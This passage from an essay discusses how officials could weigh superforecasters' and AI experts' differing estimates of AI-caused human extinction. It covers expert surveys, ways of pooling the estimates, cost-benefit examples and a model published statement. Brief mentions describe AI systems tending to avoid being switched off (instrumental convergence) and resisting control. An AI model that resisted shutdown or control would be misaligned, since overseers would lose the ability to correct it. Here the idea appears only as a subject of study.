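with both chances assuming that the superforecasters have said 0.38%. Full deference to the superforecasters is right only if this fraction is one, so that the experts' worry has no further connection with the real danger. If the experts are even twice as likely to be this worried in a world heading for extinction, 0.38% should become about 0.76%. The condition is just as strict for deference to the experts. If the superforecasters are twice as likely to give so low an estimate in a safe world, 3% should become about 1.5%.

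Nobody can measure these fractions for extinction. But the tournament gave each group months to read the other's reasons, so each could have used the other's knowledge in its estimate. Supporters of either group can argue that it heard the other out and still answered 0.38%, for the superforecasters, or 3%, for the experts. But if participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their own views, as Karger and colleagues suspect, neither group absorbed much from the other. Experts who work at AI companies also know things that they are not allowed to share in a tournament. So there is little reason to think that either estimate meets the condition.

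### Arguments, numbers and credentials

An official might still have reason to give one group much more weight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

An official cannot check many of the technical arguments, such as whether AI models will keep improving as developers add computing power, but can see whether each side answers the other's objections. A side that answers every objection probably knows more than one that repeatedly fails to. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because people can practise them. In the AI debate, both sides kept answering objections. The two groups in the 2023 project also produced largely matching lists of the best arguments for each view, so comparing their answers gives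 an official little reason to prefer either group.

Officials do have expertise on some parts of the dispute, however. Someone who has regulated chemicals or aircraft for twenty years knows a good deal about whether governments notice dangers in time, perhaps more than either group, and can judge the arguments on that point directly.

More superforecasters (88) than AI experts (29) estimated the risk of extinction, but that is a reason to favour the superforecasters only if people reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers provide no more evidence than one. Neither group is that dependent, but superforecasters have discussed forecasts with one another for years, and some experts borrowed their estimates from Toby Ord's book. People who talk to one another can still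 add evidence, for example by looking hard for flaws in a colleague's reasoning and finding none. A panel could ask its members how they reached their estimates and whose they had seen first.

In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, because established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered its methods and accept its basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and study models. A job in AI safety is more relevant to extinction risk, but employers there probably prefer applicants who take the danger seriously, so the job is partly evidence that someone holds the belief in dispute. Superforecasters, by contrast, earn their title through measured results, whatever they believe. But they earned it by forecasting events such as wars, elections and treaties, and neither their title nor the experts' credentials certify skill at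 judging extinction risk.

Some people are both superforecasters and specialists in AI risk. Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* profiles an AI risk specialist who qualified as a superforecaster in the third season of the Good Judgment Project and later became a chapter lead for the *International AI Safety Report*. A panel would benefit from recruiting such people, but there may not be enough of them to form a third group.

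### The case for superforecasters

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2000 could tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson who knows no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer has some special knowledge. Superforecasters earned their reputation in much this way, by accurately predicting events that anyone could later check.

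The eclipse example also shows why it is hard to apply superforecasters' record to extinction. Eclipses are much alike, but an AI that could kill everyone would be unlike anything in the short-range tournaments where they earned that record. Goldman adds that a right answer is more impressive when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one drug in thousands that works. The question of whether AI will cause extinction by a given date has only two possible answers, and "no" has been right every time so far, so someone who says "no" out of habit has the same record as someone who understands the danger.

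Base rates are also one of superforecasters' best tools, and there is none for extinction by AI. For risks with a good base rate, such as asteroids, superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that before the tournament he had thought experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. Their agreement with the superforecasters about natural disasters is evidence against that. It also suggests that superforecasters have no great advantage over experts even when a base rate is available.

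A second argument for superforecasters is that their careers do not depend on AI. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a difference can arise without anyone lying, because interests can distort sincere opinions. Most superforecasters have much less to gain or lose from what the public believes about AI risk than people in the AI industry do.

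Superforecasters have an interest in the reputation of their own methods. Good Judgment sells their forecasts and, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), objects to how the Forecasting Research Institute summarised a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters. This conflict of interest is much weaker than owning shares in an AI company, and it concerns who forecasts best, not whether AI is dangerous. But it could make superforecasters slow to accept that their usual methods fail on AI.

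The third argument is that the Good Judgment Project picked superforecasters for their accuracy on world events, not for their views on AI. That is true, but superforecasters chose whether to enter the tournament, and a few stayed away because they thought the experts were plainly wrong. The selection may also have favoured people inclined to expect little change, since most things change little in the few months a short-range contest covers. That inclination serves forecasters badly at the start of a rapid change, which may be partly why superforecasters underestimated AI progress so much.

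### The case for experts

AI experts know how the technology works, and this matters most when the past is a poor guide. A generalist can observe that society usually adopts new technologies slowly, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests is likely to keep doing so afterwards, or which safety methods would still work on a more capable system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the experts were also more accurate than the superforecasters on the four AI questions that have resolved. Both groups also forecast how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024, with the experts predicting about $65 million and the superforecasters $35 million. Karger expected both figures to be too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off.

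The main reply is that people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Suppose that 80 students think the risk of extinction is 1% and 20 think it is 10%. If one in 20 of the first group and one in four of the second go into AI safety, the field gains four people who say 1% and five who say 10%. The median estimate is 1% among all the students but 10% among those who enter the field, even though none of them has learned anything new about the risk.

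Nuclear experts' estimates also fit the explanation that people already worried about a risk are more likely to study it. Their median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI. But people who study nuclear war may well know of dangers that generalists underrate. Experts selected this way can still be right, and some presumably entered the field because they had examined the arguments and found them good. Even so, an official cannot attribute the whole gap between the groups to superior knowledge. A study that asked students for estimates before they chose a specialty, and again some years later, could help separate the effects of selection and knowledge.

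Experts in industry have interests that could lead them to understate or overstate the risk. An employee with shares in an AI company could lose money if fear of extinction led governments to restrict its products. The same employee could gain if the warnings convinced investors that the technology was powerful, or led to rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the risk seriously. An official therefore can't correct for these interests by moving every industry estimate in the same direction.

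A warning deserves more trust when the speaker gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon left a job at Anthropic before warning the public about AI, which is good evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. Biases that a whole field shares are harder to deal with. Goldman points out that they make agreement among the field's members less informative, and that a research community competing for money may habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders. This concern applies to safety researchers and to developers who want to reassure the public.

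### What Field's survey found

Deferring to experts also requires choosing which ones. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it below 1%. To find out why experts differ, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses.

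Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the averages.

| Statement, paraphrased | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate AI's catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always switch off an AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Current methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
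| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

About 77% of all respondents agreed with the last statement and 43% with the first, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently take a 1% risk seriously and think that people who say 50% are exaggerating. So an official who hears that most experts are concerned learns very little about how large they think the risk is.

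Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it less well were more likely to think that people overstate the risk. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those less familiar with it, 41% thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject.

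Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, an official should give more weight to the experts who know it, and these experts tend to be more worried. But selection would produce the same pattern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. People who know a subject's vocabulary are more likely to believe its claims whether the subject is seismology or astrology, so the link between vocabulary and belief doesn't show that the claims are true.

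The link in Field's data is also weak, though Field calls it strong in the paper's conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risk is −0.23, so differences in familiarity explain about 5% of the variation in that opinion. A handful of people may account for most of that correlation. The safety researchers' averages on all nine of Field's statements are exact sevenths, so there were probably seven of them. Most came from the fellowship that funded the study. If the seven averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale of 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged about 1.1, which would be consistent with the published percentages, the difference between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.2. The survey may mainly show that safety researchers know their field's terms and worry about AI risk.

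An experiment within the survey could have helped decide between ignorance and selection as the explanation. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Opinions hardly changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. This is only weak evidence against ignorance, because just 87 people reached this part of the survey and five minutes is too short to master a subject.

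The 2023 project is better evidence about superforecasters, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and still put the risk at about 0.1%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates, though it may explain why some machine-learning researchers are unworried.

### Why Karger does not choose

Karger, a superforecaster who led the tournament, declines to favour either group in his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He sees a case for the superforecasters in their track record, and a case for the experts if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can keep up.

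He also rejects the assumption that the truth must lie between the two estimates. Researchers have hardly tested how well people forecast very unlikely events, so both estimates could be too high. Both could also be too low, since the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. He describes an experiment with members of the public that casts further doubt on both numbers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of eight to ten rare events, such as death by lightning, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a later test without the rarest events, several people chose the lowest number on the list. These people may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

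At the time of the interview, nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, so their estimates might not change. If they did change, the choice between 0.38% and 3% would matter less than how the organisers had asked the question.

Karger advises running the analysis with each group's estimate. If both estimates lead to the same decision, the official does not need to choose between the groups; otherwise, the official should be less confident in the decision. This advice is sound, but it does not cover what to do when the estimates lead to different decisions and the official cannot wait.

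Officials will be tempted to trust a group less when its estimates differ from their own. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, described this happening. Before seeing the results, Rodriguez would have trusted the superforecasters, but when their estimates turned out lower than Rodriguez's own, the experts suddenly seemed more credible. Rodriguez found this reaction suspicious. A government can guard against it by deciding which kinds of evidence will count, and publishing that decision, before it collects any estimates.

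### Deferring on parts of the question

Three of Goldman's tests (arguments, agreement and credentials) do little to separate the superforecasters from the experts. The test of interests moderately favours the superforecasters. Track records separate the two groups most clearly, but they favour different groups on different subjects, so an official could reasonably trust one group on one part of the problem and not on another.

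The experts have the better record on the speed of AI progress. In 2022 they expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, while the superforecasters expected this by 2050. Deferring to the experts on speed would have mattered a good deal then, but it matters less now because by spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. The experts' remaining advantage is mostly that those who work at AI companies know about unreleased models.

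Neither group has a record that justifies deference on how much harm advanced AI would do. AI researchers know most about whether a system might resist control, but whether it could kill everyone is largely a question about disease, weapons and food supplies. In the 2023 project, one of the sceptics' most informative questions was whether a panel of superforecasters would conclude by 2030 that a technology able to cause human extinction was very likely to exist by 2100. The sceptics' low estimates apparently rested partly on doubts that any such technology was coming. An official panel should put that question to biologists and weapons specialists.

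The case for deferring to superforecasters is strongest on how society will respond to AI, at least for the next few years. They proved themselves on questions like whether a government will pass a law or two countries will sign a treaty. Their record is much weaker evidence that they can predict how institutions will behave in 2070. Karger suspects that disagreements about how society responds to danger go beyond AI, and his favourite example is whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Historians have evidence on that, and officials could ask both groups about it to see whether people who think the world was lucky to avoid catastrophe also give higher estimates of AI extinction risk.

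Some invented numbers show what splitting the question could do. Each probability assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives in time | 80% | 60% |
| It becomes able and inclined to kill everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Society fails to stop it | 20% | 6% |
| *Extinction* | *3.2%* | *0.36%* |

If an official uses the experts' figure for the first row, 10% to 20% for the second, and the superforecasters' 6% for the third, the resulting risk is about 0.5% to 1%. But the 6% may depend on the superforecasters' expectation that AI will arrive slowly and give governments time to prepare. If they doubled it after assuming the experts' faster timetable, the risk would be about 1% to 2%. To get their revised figure, the official would have to ask them the third question again under that assumption. The official body would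 then have to defend the published result as its own judgment, because neither group would have given that estimate.

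## Publishing both estimates, one pooled estimate or none

An official who trusts each group on different parts of the question produces a new number and has to defend it. Many official bodies would rather avoid this, and could instead combine the two groups' estimates with a formula, publish both, or give no number.

### Combining 0.38% and 3%

The simple average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. The researchers in the 2023 project combined probabilities in another way, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which finds the midpoint by ratio instead of by difference. The analyst turns each probability into odds, multiplies the two, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

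√(0.0038 ÷ 0.9962 × 0.03 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.01086

0.01086 ÷ 1.01086 ≈ 1.07%

This is about 2.8 times the superforecasters' estimate, and the experts' estimate is about 2.8 times as high again.

The simple average is correct if an official thinks that exactly one group is right and that each is equally likely to be. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups missed the truth by a similar factor, one too low and the other too high. Nobody knows which of these describes the tournament, and a low estimate affects the two formulas very differently. If the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%, the simple average would be 1.5%, but the geometric mean would be 0.018%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on how carefully people choose among tiny numbers, and some participants chose them with very little care.

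Weighting the medians by headcount makes the pooled estimate depend on how many people from each group were recruited, even though it sounds fairer. With the tournament's 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the weighted average is 1.03%. If the same two medians had come from groups the size of LEAP's, with 60 superforecasters and 339 experts, it would be 2.6%.

The formula matters even more if the analyst pools individual answers instead of medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts 163 of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, including those of specialists in other fields, to yearly risks. The mean was 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. Over the 78 years to 2100, these come to roughly 9%, 1% and 0.4%. An official who pools the answers to avoid choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts'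 3% could therefore get anything from about 0.4% to 9%, depending on the formula.

The mean is high because of a few very worried people, one of whom put the risk by 2100 above 90%. The geometric mean is instead sensitive to very low answers, and a single zero makes it zero. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo left these answers out, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely sure of humanity's survival and that these participants probably meant only that the risk was astronomically low. That is sensible, but it means the people who thought the risk lowest had no effect on the result.

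Pooling improved accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions because people's errors partly cancelled out. The same could happen with extinction estimates, but nobody can check. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining baseless numbers produces only a single baseless number. Even if the individual estimates have some basis, pooling them adds no evidence, and a single pooled figure hides how far apart they were.

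### When the choice of group changes a decision

A cost-benefit example shows when it matters to an official which estimate is right. Suppose the US government is considering a measure that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by one hundredth of its current level, and that the risk is the same every year from 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% is then 0.0049% a year, and the experts' 3% is 0.039%. Multiplying these by 340 million Americans gives the average number of deaths a year. The last column shows one hundredth of those deaths multiplied by $13 million, roughly the value US agencies put on preventing one death.

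| Estimate of extinction by 2100 | Average US deaths a year | Yearly value of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 16,600 | $2.2 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.07% | 47,100 | $6.1 billion |
| Simple average, 1.69% | 74,300 | $9.7 billion |
| Experts, 3% | 132,800 | $17.3 billion |

If the measure costs $1 billion a year, it is worth the money on both groups' estimates, and at $30 billion it is worth it on neither, so in those cases the official does not need to choose between them. At $5 billion, it is worth the money on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. It is also worth it on both pooled figures, but an official who saw only a pooled figure would not learn that the two groups' estimates lead to different decisions. At $8 billion, the decision depends on which formula is used to pool the estimates.

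The choice of group changes the result by a factor of eight, but other assumptions can change it more. If the government valued all 8.2 billion people alive as it values Americans, the benefits would be 24 times as large, and the $30 billion measure would pass on both estimates. If the measure cut the risk by a tenth instead of a hundredth, the benefits would be ten times as large. Few officials could say with confidence which of those cuts a new testing rule would achieve.

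Both groups' forecasts also contradict the assumption of a constant yearly risk, since both expected most of the danger to come later. If the measure protects people only until 2030, spreading the tournament's 2030 forecasts over eight years makes it worth about $1.1 billion a year on the experts' estimate and $5.5 million on the superforecasters'. The $1 billion measure, which seemed justified on either estimate, is now barely worth its cost on the experts' estimate and costs about 180 times what it is worth on the superforecasters'. An official should therefore test a temporary measure against forecasts for the years in which it would operate.

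### Clancy's study of the returns to science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy ran both groups' forecasts through one model, although the forecasts were about biological risk, not AI. He asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones at an earlier date, exposing people to that danger for an extra year.

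Clancy used the answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts to estimate the danger. The estimate required many assumptions, such as that a pandemic killing between 10% and 99.9% of humanity would kill 20% on average. Clancy then looked for the point at which the harm would cancel the benefits.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance that a person dies in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
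| Good done by $1 spent on science, compared with $1 given to someone earning $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Added yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the long-run future above which faster science does net harm, in years of present world welfare | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 470 |

The choice of group hardly matters in the first two rows, which exclude extinction. The experts' figure for deaths is 18 times the superforecasters', but faster science would do net harm only if deaths were at least 0.13% a year, more than three times the experts' figure.

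The possibility of extinction changes the answer, because extinction would also destroy everything people might achieve later. Someone who values humanity's long-run future at 1,000 times the welfare of everyone alive today over one year should want science to slow down if they accept the experts' forecasts, but speed up if they accept the superforecasters'.

Clancy thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right. One reason is that the participants most worried about AI also gave estimates of the risk from natural catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, that were 14 times as high as those of the least worried, which suggests general pessimism. But even if the superforecasters are probably right, that does not justify using their estimate alone. Giving their estimate three-quarters of the weight and the experts' a quarter puts the yearly chance of extinction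 at about 0.0058%, which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure. At that level of risk, under the same model, faster science would do net harm if the future were worth more than very roughly 500 to 2,500 years of present welfare.

Clancy acknowledges this problem and does not treat the three-in-four judgement as decisive. Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, partly because thought experiments like this one are a poor guide so far from historical experience. A reader who trusts the experts more can use the other column and disagree, which would have been much harder if Clancy had published only the results for the preferred group.

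### What publishing both achieves, and what it leaves out

Readers who have both estimates can calculate a pooled one, but they can't recover 0.38% and 3% from a published figure of 1.07%. Publishing both also keeps the official body from making a choice for readers and hiding it in a formula, and it lets a finance ministry test its own costs against each estimate.

The danger of publishing both estimates is that people will quote whichever one suits them. A company that opposes a rule will cite 0.38%, and a campaigner who wants one will cite 3%. Publishing only one would not prevent this, because both figures have been public since 2023, and it would help one side. An official body can make selective quotation a little harder by putting both estimates in one sentence, together with the event and the date. Dates are easily misreported. For example, Shendruk quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate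 of more than 10% "within the next decade" and then describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which cuts the period by more than half.

Another objection is that printing the two estimates as equals creates false balance, as when a newspaper gives equal space to a geologist and someone who thinks the Earth is flat. That would be true if an official body had good evidence that one group was much better at judging extinction risk. Nobody has that evidence, since the case for each group depends on skills that neither has shown on this question. But the body would still need to explain why it chose these two groups. The tournament also recruited specialists in extinction risk in general, whose median for AI was 4.75%, according to Shendruk. Printing their estimate too would make the superforecasters look more like outliers.

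Two medians also wrongly suggest that the members of each group in the tournament agreed with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give each group's quartiles, the answers that cut off its lowest and highest quarters.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
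| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

At least a quarter of the AI experts gave lower estimates than the typical superforecaster. The experts' upper-quartile estimate was 48 times their lower-quartile estimate, a gap six times as large as the one between the two groups' medians. Whether someone is an AI expert is therefore a poor guide to their estimate. The experts disagreed even more about the risk over the next few years, with answers from one in 100 billion to one in ten, as titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

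An official statement should give the quartiles of a group's forecasts, because a margin of error would not show how much its members disagree. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was surprised that the published 95% intervals for extinction from any cause were so narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Another reader explained that these intervals describe uncertainty about a group's median. That median can be known precisely even when the group's members disagree wildly.

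### Asking for odds instead of percentages

Both estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In the experiment on the public that Karger described, the researchers showed people examples of rare events and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. After these changes, the medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

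titotal puts this down to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. "1 in X" makes people think of lotteries, and a percentage makes them think of numbers between 1 and 100. Since the two medians cannot both be right, at least one of the two ways of asking must have produced answers that were wrong by a huge factor. The experiment does not show which, or why, because the researchers changed two things at once. The examples alone might have caused the fall. One reader of the announcement suggested giving the same rare events as percentages to one set of people, and odds with commoner examples, such as rolling a five on a die, to another.

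An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's own participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is likely, but even a much smaller effect could be enormous. A reader asked what would happen if asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The medians would then be 0.00038% for superforecasters and 0.0003% for experts, both negligible, with the experts' slightly lower. These reductions are invented. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's topics for future research. Measuring the real reductions would take a single survey, and a government that plans to publish such estimates should pay for it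 first.

The format also affects readers, but in the opposite direction. In the experiments in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people thought a risk was higher when they saw it as "1 in X" than as a percentage. The difference was about 30 percentage points, though it may shrink for very small risks, and the lowest risk compared was 0.1%. So asking forecasters for odds may lower their estimates, and printing those estimates as odds may then make them look more alarming.

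### The case for giving no number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use any of these figures. They argue that for extinction by AI there are no similar past events and no theory to calculate from, so forecasters can only offer their own judgement. An insurer, by contrast, can base an estimate of a driver's accident risk on accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics.

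They also argue that a forecaster's record cannot show that this judgement is good. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%, and so might say 1% when the true probability is one in a million. The tournament had 59 questions, but an organiser would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better.

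They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and cautious forecasters will give high estimates under the logarithmic score because the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is unlimited. The selection argument has some force, but the scoring argument does not apply to the tournament's headline figures, because participants earned nothing for their own estimates of extinction.

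Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is about legitimacy. If a government forbids companies to release AI models openly, some people will lose money and freedom, and the government owes them reasons they could accept. "The median expert said 3%" isn't one if the expert can't explain where the 3% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers help people communicate. Experts were baffled when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

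Hickman (2024) replied the following month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and co-wrote the tournament paper with Karger and colleagues, so this is an insider's defence of forecasting. Hickman's main point is that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that good policies should suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Readers will also interpret a word such as "negligible" very differently.

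Numbers also make it possible to catch mistakes, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. This is probably a slip, because Hickman calls the change tenfold and a tenfold increase would be consistent with the other figures, but readers could not have found it if the sceptic had moved from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

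Hickman also shows how a forecast can track a changing danger. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before it happened. During those weeks, some commentators still predicted that Russia would not invade. This is good evidence for using numerical forecasts of war, but much weaker evidence for using them for extinction, because the users could watch troops gathering at a border and the question had an answer within three months.

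The two sides agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for explaining its methods, support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and do not want forecasters to stop publishing. Hickman thinks the early signs of a catastrophe matter more to policymakers than the exact spread of extinction estimates. They disagree about whether a government may let an extinction estimate influence a costly decision.

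Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This rule has the same effect as assuming a very low estimate, even though it does not state one. If the risk of extinction by 2100 is one in a million, the measure in the cost-benefit example is worth about $570,000 a year. The rule would reject it at $1 billion unless it had other benefits, such as preventing cyberattacks, even though the measure passes the cost-benefit test at both groups' median estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to prove the need for it. That is a respectable political principle, but it does not show that the risk is low. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, a good policy should also turn out well when the risk is high.

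Another reader pointed out that every cost-benefit calculation of this kind compares a policy with doing nothing. "Doing nothing" is clear for asteroids but less so for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable. Their customers want products that follow instructions. The tournament's estimates reflect whatever safety work each participant expected, and nobody knows how much that was. An official evaluating a particular rule should ask forecasters for two estimates, one with the rule and one without it.

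### A specimen statement

The two estimates can mislead readers if an official body publishes them without context, but most of the remedies are simple. The following statement gives both estimates, with the definition of extinction, dates, sample sizes and spread.

> In a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100 at 0.38% (38 in 10,000), and the median AI expert put it at 3% (300 in 10,000). "Extinction" here includes a fall in the world population to below 5,000. Opinions varied widely within both groups. Of the 88 superforecasters, a quarter answered 1% or more and a quarter close to zero. Of the 29 AI experts, a quarter answered 12% or more and a quarter 0.25% or less. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy on questions about the next two years or so. The AI experts know more about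 the technology, but they were volunteers and may not represent their field. Nobody has a record of accuracy on extinction. Participants answered in percentages and might have answered differently if asked for odds. This department has not adopted either estimate or combined them. When it uses them to assess a policy, it will publish the result for each and state whether the difference changes its decision. Karger and colleagues describe the tournament in the *International Journal of Forecasting* (2025).

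The statement gives each median in two formats because neither is neutral. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends using two formats, and warns against comparing risks written as "1 in X" with different values of X. Readers who saw "1 in 263" beside "1 in 33" might think the first risk was greater because 263 is the larger number. When both risks are given out of 10,000, readers only have to compare 38 with 300.

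The statement is far longer than "experts' views vary widely", and most newspapers will print only its first sentence, so that sentence contains both medians, the event and the period. The promise in the last paragraph matters more for policy, because it commits the department to showing where the disagreement affects a decision. For the $5 billion measure, the department would have to write that the benefits exceed the cost on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters', and a minister who approved the measure would then have to explain why.

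The department would also need to replace the figures when better ones become available. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and the newer surveys of experts and AI models asked about catastrophe instead of extinction. The department could ask both groups the same extinction question every year, with half of each group answering in percentages and half in odds.
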